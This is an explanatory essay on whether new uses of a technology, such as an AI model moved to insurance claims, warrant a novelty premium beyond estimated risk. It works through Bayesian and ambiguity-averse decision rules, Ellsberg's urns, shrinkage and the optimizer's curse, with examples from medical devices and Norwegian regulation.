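# Should a new use of a technology get extra caution beyond its estimated risk?

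## What it means to count novelty separately from risk

Before a hospital, an airline or a government office uses a technology, someone usually estimates how likely it is to do harm and how bad the harm would be, and weighs that risk against the benefit. A proposed use may have no track record even if the technology has worked well for years, because nobody has yet applied it to that task, in that place, with those people. When the estimated risk of such a use is acceptable, some people think that is enough to go ahead, while others think the newness of the use is a reason for caution beyond the risk already estimated.

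The question comes up in spaceflight, aviation, medicine and road transport. It comes up unusually often with artificial intelligence (AI), because people can switch a general-purpose system from drafting letters to sorting insurance claims without changing it.

### New systems and new uses

A use case is a task, a setting and a group of affected people for which someone deploys a system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use "deployment context" to mean the intended use case together with its specific environment. Under either definition, the thing to judge is the system in its use. Novelty of use is how little past experience with a system resembles the proposed use. There is no past experience with a newly developed system, so all of its uses are new. An old system can also have a new use, and this case is harder because people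 are tempted to extend their confidence from its good record to a setting where that record may not apply.

Norwegian industrial rules treat new uses of known technology as new technology. Havtil's *§ 14a Qualification and use of new technology and new methods*, from the country's petroleum safety regulator, includes "known products used in a new way" in new technology. DNVGL's *Qualification of New Technology* (2011), a recommended practice from a company that certifies ships and offshore plants, includes proven technology in a new environment, and says that proven components in a novel assembly may also count as new technology.

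Surgical mesh, which surgeons implant to support weakened tissue, shows how much risk can depend on use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) summary *Urogynecologic Surgical Mesh Implants* describes three pelvic procedures that use mesh, each with its own risks and benefits. In 2011 the FDA's advisory panel favoured moving mesh for repairing pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina into the high-risk class of devices, but keeping mesh for repairing the same condition through the abdomen in the low-to-moderate class. The FDA reclassified mesh for vaginal prolapse repair in 2016 and ordered the remaining products off the market in 2019. Later results from three manufacturers' studies showed outcomes at 36 months similar to those of repair without mesh, but the agency kept to its view because mesh adds hazards of its own, such as erosion. The FDA acted because of reported complications,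 not because the procedure was new.

An FDA warning about surgical robots comes closer to the present question. Surgeons were using the robots for mastectomy, a use the FDA had not authorised. The agency urged caution about using them for mastectomy and other cancer surgery, citing a lack of evidence that these uses were safe and effective.

Novelty of use is broader than what machine-learning researchers call out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data developers used to train or test a system. An assistant that has answered billing questions for a shop may get the same kinds of questions when a hospital adopts it, but a wrong answer could then harm different people.

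### Known odds, ambiguity and unforeseen outcomes

People can also be ignorant about a new use in different ways. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (Svetlova and van Elst, 2012) sorts the economic literature by what people know: both the possible outcomes and their probabilities, the outcomes but not the probabilities, or only some of the outcomes.

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved the word "risk" for cases with known odds, such as dice or accidents with extensive statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can collect and count a group of like instances, "because the situation dealt with is in a high degree unique". A new use fits that description rather well. Most regulators use "risk" more loosely, for the chance and size of a harm, whatever the basis for the figure. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity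 Aversion*, explain that Knight thought people facing uncertainty do form probabilities, but as estimates with no calculation or frequency to support them. Readers often take him to mean that such people have no probabilities at all.

Ambiguity is uncertainty in which people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, tied it to the amount, type and reliability of the information behind an estimate, and to how far the sources agree. Someone who faces ambiguity can still estimate the probabilities, but she has little reason to rely on her estimate and may know this. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown odds when the best estimate is the same. Ellsberg reported this preference among people choosing between bets on coloured balls.

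Novelty and ambiguity often go together. Ellsberg's examples of things likely to seem ambiguous include the results of research and development and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. But he also observed that ambiguity may be high when information is plentiful and conflicting, and that can happen with a decades-old technology.

An unforeseen outcome is one missing from the list of outcomes used to estimate risk. For an AI assistant in a claims office, the list might include wrong decisions and leaked files but omit the possibility that clerks slowly lose the skill to check its work. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) describes the standard theory of choice as working with a set of labelled possibilities and an unlabelled remainder that the theory takes to be impossible. The remainder therefore adds nothing to the expected loss. An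 analyst can add "something else" to the list, but the loss it would cause is hard to estimate. The economist George Shackle noticed a further difficulty, which Svetlova and van Elst recount. Probabilities must add up to one, so a sixth possibility has to take its share from the five already listed, even if nobody has learned anything that makes those five less likely.

### Two decision rules and an example

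The raw estimate is the risk figure produced by tests and expert judgement. The adjusted estimate is that figure corrected for known error and for how similar cases turned out. Suppose harm in comparable projects has occurred at three times the rate experts predicted. A raw estimate of 1 in 300,000 then becomes an adjusted estimate of 1 in 100,000. The past cases used for comparison are called the reference class. This class is hard to choose for a new use because, as Knight argued, nothing in the past matches it closely.

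The ordinary rule is to deploy if the expected benefit minus the expected loss is positive. Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, set out the general form, with serious doubts about it: multiply the good in each possible consequence by its probability, add up the products for each course of action, and let the totals fix the order of preference. For a system that handles N cases a year, with a benefit b per case, a chance p of a harmful error per case and a cost H per error, this becomes:

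deploy if N × b − N × p × H > 0

The modified rule puts something other than zero on the right-hand side:

deploy only if N × b − N × p × H > k(n)

The novelty of the use is n, and k(n) is the novelty premium, the extra expected benefit that a new use must offer beyond what its estimated risk requires. The premium is zero for a fully familiar use and grows with n. In both rules, p must be the adjusted estimate. If p were the raw estimate, the premium might only make up for the missing adjustment.

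Suppose an AI assistant handles 100,000 cases a year, each worth $20, and a harmful error costs $1 million. The yearly benefit is $2 million. In its familiar use, the assistant has made 10 harmful errors in 1,000,000 cases, or 1 in 100,000. At that rate, the operator expects one harmful error a year, which leaves an expected gain of $1 million. The operator now proposes a new use with the same volume and stakes. The adjusted estimate of the error rate is also 1 in 100,000, so the expected gain is the same. But this estimate rests on judgement and about 2,000 trial cases, none of which ended in a harmful error. Suppose also that the operator weighs losses in proportion to their size, with no extra aversion to large ones.

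The estimate for the familiar use is far better supported by evidence than the estimate for the new one. Either use breaks even at 2 harmful errors per 100,000 cases. For the familiar use, a 95% confidence interval around the observed rate runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 100,000, and the use pays for itself across that whole range. The trial of the new use is too small to show the same. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, a run of 2,000 cases would have no harmful errors 98% of the time. At ten times that rate, with losses of $10 million a year, it would still have none about 82% of the time. The estimate for the new use therefore depends almost entirely on judgement. Experts might think it 90% likely that the true rate is 0.5 per 100,000 and 10% likely that it is 5.5. The average is still 1 per 100,000, but there is now a 90% chance of gaining $1.5 million a year and a 10% chance of losing $3.5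 million.

Under the ordinary rule both uses go ahead. Under the modified rule the familiar use still goes ahead, but the new one does so only if the premium is small enough. It passes with a premium of $500,000 and fails with one of $1 million or more. Any such premium is equivalent to a stricter limit on the error rate. The ordinary rule accepts any rate below 2 per 100,000, and the $500,000 premium lowers that limit to 1.5 per 100,000.

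### Three meanings of "independent"

People who say that novelty should count separately from estimated risk may be making quite different claims, and someone could accept one and reject the others.

They may mean that novelty predicts harm that the estimate misses. This is a factual claim, which one can test by comparing forecasts with results in new uses. If it is true, the estimate should be higher, and raising it removes this reason for a premium. Ellsberg, who took the dislike of unknown odds seriously, agreed that any scrap of evidence about likelihood "should already be represented in those estimates". The estimates in the example have already been adjusted, so anyone who asks for a premium on this ground must think the adjustment was too small.

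Even if the adjustment was right, one may still think that two equal estimates deserve different treatment when one of them is poorly grounded. That is a claim about how to choose, so no record of past forecasts could refute it by itself. Keynes asked almost the same question, whether, of two equal probabilities, we should prefer the one that rests on more knowledge, and found it "highly perplexing". He leaned towards yes, other things being equal, but knew of no principle for calculating how much the difference should count. Anyone who wants to set a novelty premium has the same problem. Knight wrote that the expected reward must grow with the degree of felt uncertainty. This supports a novelty premium less than it seems to, because his felt uncertainty also covers measurable odds, and in the same chapter he says that in a single instance it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty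 is measurable.

A novelty trigger is a procedural rule that requires extra steps, such as review or a trial, because a use is new, whatever its estimated risk. Havtil, for example, requires a company that uses a known product in a new way to show, by qualification or testing, that it can meet the applicable requirements. CCS Norway's *Developing Longship key lessons learned*, on a Norwegian carbon capture and storage project, gives a similar rule, under which a technology needs qualification unless it is proven and well known in the current area of application. Neither rule requires the new use to offer a larger benefit, so someone who rejects that requirement can still support a trigger, provided that the extra steps reveal enough to justify taking them.

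In a single decision, the first two of these claims can be impossible to tell apart, because demanding an extra $500,000 from the new use has the same effect as adding half an error a year to its estimate. Later evidence can distinguish them. Suppose the new use goes ahead and, after ten years, has produced 10 harmful errors in 1,000,000 cases. Adding the half-error turns out to have been a mistake. The premium for poor grounding is no longer needed, because the new use now has as long a record as the old one had, but the premium was not refuted in the same way, since the best estimate was 1 in 100,000 all along. A trigger would have taken effect at the start, before the first ordinary case.

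The operator must decide whether to treat two uses alike when each is expected to yield $1 million a year. One view is that it should, because a good risk estimate already includes whatever novelty implies about harm. Another is that unknown odds deserve extra caution even when the best estimates match. A third view focuses on outcomes that nobody listed. The precautionary principle favours protective action before proof of harm, and Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, interpret it as a rule of thumb for people who may meet unfavourable surprises. A fourth view favours staged deployment, which means releasing a system to a small part of its intended use first and expanding as evidence comes in. A fifth is that people already judge new risks too harshly, so extra caution would add to an existing error.

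## The view that a good risk estimate already includes novelty

People who would treat the operator's two uses alike regard newness as evidence of how likely harm is. Their risk estimate already takes that evidence into account, so they see no reason to add caution for novelty.

### Why a further penalty counts the same facts twice

The view rests on subjective expected utility theory, often called Bayesian decision theory, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. She can have such a belief about an event with no precedent. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory its axioms in 1954. *Risk Analysis and Decision Theory* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2015) explains how probabilities follow from choices. Someone who would rather bet on event E than on event F for the same prize must think E more likely, and if all her choices satisfy Savage's axioms, exactly one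 set of probabilities fits them. A manager can therefore compare a bet that the next case in the new use will end in a harmful error with a bet, for the same prize, that a blind draw from 100,000 balls will pick the only red one. If she has no preference, her probability of the error is 1 in 100,000, however little evidence she has.

Many statisticians resisted this. *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* describes Savage's struggle with colleagues who held to the conventional frequentist approach, which ties probability to how often something happens in repeated trials. A frequentist cannot give a new use a probability of harm until that use has a record, so any worry about thin evidence has to stay outside the estimate. Savage's successors included that worry in the estimate itself. Borgonovo and colleagues quote Kaplan and Garrick, whose definition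 of risk is standard in engineering, as saying that when data are too few, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability".

Suppose that the assistant's test results alone suggest a rate of 1 harmful error in 200,000 cases. The operator notices that the new cases differ from the test cases, that its staff have no practice catching the assistant's mistakes in them, and that 2,000 trial cases prove little. It therefore doubles its estimate to 1 in 100,000, which lowers the expected gain from $1.5 million a year to $1 million. If it then demands a novelty premium of $500,000 because the cases are unfamiliar and the trial was short, it counts the same facts twice.

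A defender of the premium can reply that it is a response to weak evidence, not a second count of the harm the evidence points to. Holders of the view then ask who is worse off because the evidence is weak. If more people would suffer errors, the estimate should include a higher expected number of errors. If the public would be angrier about an error in an untried use, the estimate should include a higher cost per error. If nobody would be worse off, they see no reason to give up $500,000 of benefit.

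A premium can lead the operator to choose the more harmful use. Suppose another familiar use has the same volume and benefit as the new one but an expected 1.4 harmful errors a year, which gives it an expected gain of $600,000. The new use has an expected gain of $1 million, but the premium reduces that to $500,000. An operator that could run only one of them would therefore pick the familiar use and expect 0.4 more harmful errors a year.

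Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, compare two chemicals. Chemical A causes cancer at a known rate of 1 in 10,000 for each year of exposure. Chemical B is 95% likely to be harmless and 5% likely to cause cancer at a rate of 1 in 1,000. The chance of getting cancer from B is therefore 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half the chance from A, though intuition may favour A because B might carry the much higher rate. Risk aversion is no reason to prefer A, because with either chemical the person gets cancer or does not, and only the probability differs. Someone could still prefer A on the grounds that unknown odds are bad in themselves, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that this view commits people to choices few would defend, such as letting money already spent sway a decision.

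### Two rates with the same mean

Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, considers someone who is unsure of the probability itself. He imagines a number that anyone who knew it would adopt as the probability. In the running example, that number is the true error rate. Nobody knows it, but a person can have beliefs about it, and Howard shows that consistency requires them to use the mean of those beliefs as the probability of a single event. They must also base any decision they make without further information on that mean.

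The experts in the earlier example considered only two possible rates. Spreading belief over all possible rates is more realistic, and the gamma distribution is convenient for this. Its two parameters behave like a count of errors and a count of cases, and its mean is the errors divided by the cases. For the familiar use, the operator can take Gamma(10, 1,000,000), which matches the record of 10 errors in a million cases. For the new use, suppose the operator's beliefs fit Gamma(0.1, 10,000), which carries only as much information as a tenth of an error in 10,000 cases. Both means are 1 in 100,000.

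Under the ordinary rule, the benefit does not depend on the error rate, and the loss is a fixed multiple of that rate as long as every error does the same harm. The average rate, which is the same for both uses, is therefore the only feature of the distribution that affects the average gain. If the operator makes a single yes-or-no decision, with no chance to stop or learn, the spread cannot affect the answer. If the operator can learn, a wide spread makes a trial more valuable. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* similarly argues that, in risk analysis generally, describing the uncertainty around a probability often has no value for the decision.

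| | Familiar use, Gamma(10, 1,000,000) | New use, Gamma(0.1, 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error rate | 1 per 100,000 | 1 per 100,000 |
| Standard deviation of the rate | 0.3 per 100,000 | 3.2 per 100,000 |
| Chance that the rate is above break-even | 0.5% | 12% |
| Chance of a year with no harmful error | 39% | 79% |
| Chance of a year with ten or more | about 1 in 600,000 | 2.8% |
| Expected yearly gain if every error costs $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
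| Expected yearly gain if each further error costs $1 million more than the last | $0.45 million | −$4.5 million |

Thin evidence still affects the decision because it affects the mean. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe assessors who think a chemical's cancer risk is 90% likely to be 1 in 100,000 and 10% likely to be 1 in 10,000. The mean is 1.9 in 100,000, nearly twice the most likely figure. With rates like these, using the mean instead of the most likely figure would reduce the operator's expected gain from $1 million to $100,000. The gamma distribution for the new use has a median of about 1 in 17 million, which is much further below its mean. An operator that used the median would think the new use almost harmless, and Howard warns against using the median for this purpose.

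The spread also determines how much the estimate should change with new evidence. If the first case ends in a harmful error, the estimate for the familiar use rises from 1 to 1.1 per 100,000, while the estimate for the new use rises to 11 per 100,000, far above the break-even rate of 2. Howard found the same pattern with nuclear power plants. When one plant in a group with a low failure probability fails, the probability that a second plant will fail can rise a great deal.

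### When the spread does matter

The equal-means result depends on losses being proportional to the number of errors. Suppose instead that the first harmful error in a year costs $1 million, the second $2 million, the third $3 million and so on, perhaps because regulators and insurers lose patience. The expected loss is then $1.55 million for the familiar use and $6.5 million for the new one. The familiar use passes the ordinary rule and the new one fails it, although both have one expected error a year. The new use will probably have a year without harmful errors, but it may also have a very bad year, and losses now rise faster than the number of errors.

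Risk aversion about the total loss works in a similar way. An operator that would go bankrupt after losing $10 million can mostly ignore that danger in the familiar use, where the chance of ten or more errors in a year is about 1 in 600,000. In the new use, the chance is 2.8%. Bayesian theory accounts for this risk aversion through utility, a measure of how good or bad each outcome is. On this measure, losing $10 million can be more than ten times as bad as losing $1 million.

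Neither adjustment is extra caution for novelty itself. If a well-documented system usually ran without failures but occasionally had many in a row, and each yearly total of failures was as likely as it is for the new use, the operator should treat the two the same way.

Some people have proposed that the loss from an accident rises with the square of the number killed. A single accident that killed 1,000 people would then be as bad as a million separate deaths, which Nichols and Zeckhauser find very hard to accept. They argue that even if the proposal were true, it would be a reason to weigh large accidents more heavily, but not to inflate the estimate of how likely they are.

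### Pulling a noisy estimate toward similar cases

Holders of this view usually adjust the raw estimate by shrinkage, which moves a noisy estimate toward the average of its reference class. Noisier estimates are moved further.

Error rates can differ by factors of ten or more, so it helps to work with their base-10 logarithms, on which 1 in 10,000 is −4 and 1 in 100,000 is −5. Suppose that past new uses of similar systems had error rates that averaged −4 on this scale, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The operator has a raw estimate of −5 for its proposed use. Suppose too that raw estimates of this kind have a standard error of 0.5, so that they are commonly off by a factor of about three. If both distributions are normal, the adjusted figure is a weighted average:

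weight on the raw estimate = 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5

adjusted figure = 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × (−4) = −4.5

A value of −4.5 means a rate of about 3 in 100,000. The raw estimate was half the break-even rate, but the adjusted one is above it, so the decision reverses. The adjusted figure is a median, while the decision rule uses the mean. The mean is higher, about 4.4 in 100,000, because the remaining uncertainty is skewed upward once converted back from logarithms. At that rate, the expected gain of $1 million becomes an expected loss of $2.4 million.

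Suppose a much larger trial has cut the standard error to 0.05, or about 12% either way. The weight on the raw estimate rises to 0.99, the adjusted figure is −4.99, and the use goes ahead. With this reference class, the decision changes when the standard error passes about 0.28, a factor of roughly 1.9. The use is equally new throughout, so the decision changes only because the quality of the evidence does.

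Unlike a premium, shrinkage can make a new use look safer as well as riskier. A raw estimate of −3 (1 in 1,000) with a standard error of 0.5, for example, would move to −3.5 (about 1 in 3,200). An operator that shrinks only the reassuring estimates is in effect adding a premium.

The method also covers some outcomes that nobody listed. If the reference class records how past uses turned out, its average includes harms that came as a surprise at the time. Bordley (1993), in *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities for Modelling Unforeseen Events*, reaches a related result from theory. He argues that an unforeseen event may closely resemble one on the list and should then count much as that one does, so a Bayesian should raise the probability of the listed event to cover similar unlisted ones. In a claims office, for example, the probability given to leaked files would also have to cover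 other losses of confidential data that nobody had described. For events that resemble nothing on the list, Bordley keeps the common assumption that they would be equally good or bad whatever the analyst decides, so they still drop out of the calculation.

### The optimizer's curse

Estimates with no general bias can still mislead when someone uses them to choose between options. Suppose an organisation estimates the value of several options, each estimate as likely to be too high as too low, and picks the option with the highest estimate. That option usually comes top partly because it is good and partly because its estimate is too high, so on average it will turn out worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives everyday examples, such as the checkout lane that turns out slower than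 it looked.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With thirty such options, the expected disappointment would be about 2. When the true values differ, the choice depends less on luck and the disappointment shrinks, though more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction changes the figure from 0.22 to 0.54 for true values one standard deviation apart. In that case, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time.

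Approving new uses is a choice of this kind, because the proposals that pass are the ones that look safe. Suppose a company considers many new uses from the reference class above, all with the volume and stakes of the running example, and accepts every one with a raw estimate below 2 in 100,000. With a standard error of 0.5, about 16% of the proposals pass, but only a third of those have true error rates below break-even. On the logarithmic scale, the accepted uses have raw estimates averaging −5.07 and true rates averaging −4.54, so the true rates are about three times higher than the estimates. With a standard error of 0.05, about 8% pass, and 92% of those have true rates below break-even. In both cases, the raw estimates are right on average across all the proposals, and no one has been careless or dishonest.

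The optimizer's curse is worst for the options with the noisiest estimates, and new uses will often be among them. If a company ranks familiar and new uses together, a new use that looks unusually safe is more likely than a familiar one to rank well because its risk was underestimated. This may be the best reason to recheck the estimate for a promising new use, and someone who rejects a novelty premium can still accept it.

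Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the chooser is not necessarily making bad decisions, only expecting too much from them. That is correct when all the estimates are equally noisy and one option must be chosen, because shrinkage then lowers every expectation without changing the order. It does not hold when some estimates are noisier than others, or when each option has to meet a fixed threshold, as in the company's case. Gelman notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and his own 2007 paper with two colleagues both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, a form of shrinkage that estimates the group's average and spread along with its members.

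### Whether anyone corrects the estimate

All of this requires a reference class, which Bayesian theory does not supply. In the worked example, the class averaged −4. If the operator had instead compared the proposal with the assistant's earlier uses, which averaged −5, the adjusted median would have stayed at −5. A manager who wants approval can therefore choose a class that makes the risk look low. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who defend the Bayesian approach, concede in *Rejoinder* (2009) that it does not tell people what makes beliefs reasonable or how to form them. Savage's axioms only rule out inconsistent sets of beliefs, so they cannot show that 1 in 100,000 is a better estimate than 1 in 10,000.

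The correction must also use data on actual outcomes. Shrinking a set of raw estimates toward their own average reduces random error, but if every estimate is ten times too low, the average is ten times too low as well. An organisation that never compares its forecasts with what happened cannot detect this bias.

A more practical objection is that decision-makers may never see an adjusted estimate. Nichols and Zeckhauser found that political appointees at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) usually saw only a "plausible upper bound" on cancer risk, and rarely the range of plausible risks or the most likely figure. If an organisation bases its decisions on figures that haven't been adjusted for novelty, adding a premium for novelty would not double-count it.

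People who hold this view reply that the organisation should correct the estimate. Suppose two equally new uses both have raw estimates of −5, but the well-tested one has a standard error of 0.05 and the noisy one has a standard error of 0.5. On the raw figures, each has an expected gain of $1 million a year. A premium large enough to stop the noisy use must be at least that much, so it would also stop the well-tested one and lose about $970,000 a year in expected gain. Shrinkage would stop only the noisy one.

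Adding a premium also assumes that raw estimates tend to be too low, but the EPA's tended to be too high. Assessors chose cautious values at each step and multiplied them together. Nichols and Zeckhauser calculate that setting each of five independent factors at twice its expected value makes the result 32 times too high. Such errors can also put risks in the wrong order. If substance A is truly twice as dangerous as B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten, B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A. Nichols and Zeckhauser add that this happens especially with new products, because how people will use them is hard to predict, while the risks of the older products they would replace often go unassessed. Adding a novelty premium to such estimates would make the distortion worse.

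An organisation may know that its risk estimates for new uses tend to be too low without knowing by how much. People who hold this view would still have it include a rough allowance in the error rate, where later results can show whether the allowance was too large or too small.

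## The view that unknown odds deserve a premium

An operator can correct its estimate for every known bias and still prefer the familiar use, because it knows the odds there and can only guess at them in the new use. People who hold this view want a larger benefit from the new use even when they agree that both uses average 1 harmful error in 100,000 cases. Their argument goes back to bets on coloured balls that Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, described in 1961.

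### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg imagines an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You bet on whether a ball drawn at random will be red or black, and you win $100 if you are right. You then choose between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow" for the same prize.

Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred the bets whose odds they knew. They preferred red, which wins with a probability of 1/3, to black, whose probability could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. They also preferred "black or yellow", which wins with a probability of 2/3, to "red or yellow", whose probability could be anywhere from 1/3 to 1.

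No single set of probabilities fits both choices. If people were picking the bet they thought more likely to win, their choices would imply:

P(red) > P(black)

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides of the lower line leaves black more likely than red, which contradicts the upper line. Risk aversion cannot explain this, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing. The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, an axiom under which a preference between two options should not depend on an outcome they share. A yellow ball pays nothing on both single-colour bets and $100 on both two-colour bets, so it should not affect either preference.

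A version with two urns gives some idea of how strong the preference is. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people prefer the known urn whichever colour they bet on. Many still prefer it for a bet on red when only 49 of its 100 balls are red, so with a $100 prize they give up at least $1 of an expected $50 to know the odds. People who can first draw a few balls from the unknown urn are somewhat less reluctant to bet on it, but most still prefer the known one.

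Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, without a controlled experiment, but Machina and Siniscalchi report that experimenters have since confirmed the typical choices. The pattern is less stable than textbooks suggest, however. Some experiments with losses instead of gains have found that most people prefer the unknown odds, which makes the finding harder to apply to harm. The psychologists Craig Fox and Amos Tversky found in 1995 that the effect appears when people compare a vague bet with a clear one, but not when they judge the vague bet alone. An operator that looked at the new use by itself might therefore see no need for a premium.

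The preference for known odds could be common and still be unreasonable. Ellsberg thought the more important result was that many people kept their choices after he showed them the conflict with the axioms. Savage himself was one of them, at least when Ellsberg last tested him. Ellsberg also answered the Bayesian objection that such people count the worst possibilities twice. In his reply, the person who prefers known odds stands by her best estimate and says "I'd back it if we were betting with pennies", but when the stakes are high, she also wants to know how much she might lose if that estimate is badly wrong.

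### A formula for the premium

Ellsberg turned that reply into a rule. The decider gives each option a score and picks the option with the highest:

score = ρ × est + (1 − ρ) × min

Here est is the expected gain under the best estimate, min is the lowest expected gain under any estimate that still seems reasonable, and ρ is the decision-maker's confidence in the best estimate, from 0 to 1.

Suppose the operator thinks the harm rate in the new use could reasonably be anywhere from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000. The expected yearly gain is $1.9 million at the low rate, −$8 million at the high rate, and $1 million at the best estimate. If refusing scores zero, the operator deploys only when ρ is above 8/9, or about 0.89.

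Rearranging the rule gives a novelty premium:

deploy if est > (1 − ρ) × (est − min)

The right-hand side is the premium, which is the operator's lack of confidence multiplied by the gap between its best estimate and its worst reasonable one. That gap is $9 million here. With ρ at 0.95, the premium is $450,000 and the new use passes. With ρ at 0.75, it is $2.25 million and the new use fails. The familiar use passes at any level of confidence, because even the highest rate that fits the record leaves a gain of $200,000. This formula is a principle of the kind Keynes wanted for calculating how much the difference in evidence should count, though the operator still has to choose ρ by judgement.

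### Other rules for the same range

Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, survey theories for beliefs that no single set of probabilities can express. The best known is maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave an axiomatic basis in 1989. The decider holds a set C of probability distributions and values an option by its expected utility under the least favourable member:

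value = min over P in C of E_P[utility]

The operator's least favourable rate is 1 in 10,000, which gives a value of −$8 million, so it refuses. This is Ellsberg's rule with ρ set to zero. Neither the best estimate nor the lower end of the range affects the decision. The operator would also refuse if the top of the range were 2.1 per 100,000, just past break-even.

A less gloomy rule, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in the early 1950s, mixes the ends of the range:

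value = w × worst + (1 − w) × best

With these figures the value is 1.9 − 9.9w, in millions of dollars. It is positive only if w, the weight on the worst case, is below about 0.19, so an operator that follows this rule will deploy only if it is quite optimistic. The weight reflects how pessimistic the operator is, not how likely the worst case is.

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published the smooth ambiguity model in 2005. It keeps the Bayesian's probabilities over the possible rates but changes how they enter the decision:

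value = Σ μ(p) × φ(expected utility if the rate is p)

Here μ(p) is the probability that the true rate is p, and φ is a curve that gives a bad rate more weight than its probability alone would. Suppose the operator assigns a probability of 10/11 to a rate of 1 in 1,000,000 and 1/11 to a rate of 1 in 10,000, which keeps the mean at 1 in 100,000. Let utility be money, and let φ(x) = −e^(−ax), where x is in millions of dollars and a measures the dislike of unknown odds. At a = 0.1, the new use is worth as much to the operator as a sure $470,000, so the implied premium is $530,000 and the operator goes ahead. At a = 0.2, the use is worth about −$350,000 and the operator refuses. The decision changes near a = 0.16, where an extra dollar matters about five times as much at the high rate as at the low one.

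With a = 0.1, the premium for the familiar use is only about $5,000, because its rate can't be far from the estimate. Unlike ordinary risk aversion, the curve φ applies to the average gain at each possible rate, not to the outcome of a particular year. An operator with a curved φ would therefore prefer a well-documented system to the new use even if both had the same chance of a terrible year. If φ is a straight line, the model gives the Bayesian answer, and as φ becomes very sharply curved, the answer approaches maxmin.

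Under minimax regret, which Savage put forward in 1951, the operator chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, without assigning probabilities to the possible rates. Regret is the difference between what the operator gets and what it would have got from the best choice for the true rate. The operator's regret is $8 million if it deploys and the rate is 1 in 10,000, and $1.9 million if it refuses and the rate is 1 in 1,000,000. An operator that must either deploy fully or refuse therefore refuses.

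The answer changes if the operator can send only a share d of its cases to the assistant. Its largest possible regret is then 8d if the rate turns out high and 1.9(1 − d) if it turns out low. Raising d increases one figure and lowers the other, and the larger of them is smallest where they are equal:

8d = 1.9 × (1 − d), so d = 1.9 / 9.9 ≈ 0.19

The operator deploys about 19% of the volume, or 19,000 cases a year, purely as a hedge. This lowers its largest possible regret to about $1.5 million. Anything it might learn from those cases is a further benefit that is not included in the calculation.

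| Rule | All or nothing | Any share of the volume |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain on the best estimate | Deploy | All of it |
| Maxmin | Refuse | None |
| Ellsberg's rule | Deploy if ρ is above 0.89 | All or none |
| Weighted best and worst | Deploy if the worst case gets weight below 0.19 | All or none |
| Smooth ambiguity, a = 0.1 | Deploy | 87% |
| Smooth ambiguity, a = 0.2 | Refuse | 44% |
| Minimax regret | Refuse | 19% |

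### Why the rules disagree

All of these operators face the same range of rates. They disagree partly because their rules use different parts of it: maxmin uses only the top, the Hurwicz rule uses both ends, and the smooth model uses the whole range. The rules also compare the outcome with different things. Under minimax regret, missing $1.9 million of benefit counts as a loss, but under maxmin it doesn't, because refusing is worth zero at every rate. If the top of the range were 3 per 100,000, the worst loss from deploying would be $1 million, and an all-or-nothing operator would deploy under minimax regret but still refuse under maxmin.

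Minimax regret is cautious here, but it is not really a rule of ambiguity aversion. A person who minimises regret holds back from the new use because the harm it might do is larger than the good it might do, not because she dislikes unknown odds as such. Ellsberg points out that such a person would be indifferent between the two bets in each pair on the three-colour urn.

People also have different reasons for using such rules. A person with a curved φ has probabilities and dislikes the spread. Dominitz and Manski are concerned with people who cannot form credible probabilities and so might want a choice that does tolerably well whatever the truth is. For these people, assigning a 90% chance to one rate and a 10% chance to another would be false precision. Someone who did have those probabilities would have little reason to ignore them and use only the ends of the range.

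### What insurers charge

Insurers price unknown odds for a living, so their behaviour is better evidence than bets on coloured balls. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (1989), Robin Hogarth and Howard Kunreuther asked economically sophisticated people, including professional actuaries, to price cover for losses with clear and with ambiguous probabilities. When a loss was unlikely, they set higher prices if its probability was ambiguous. This aversion to ambiguity was stronger among people pricing as firms than among people pricing as consumers, and it weakened as the loss became more likely. Losses from new uses of a well-tested system are usually unlikely, so they fall in the range where ambiguity raised prices.

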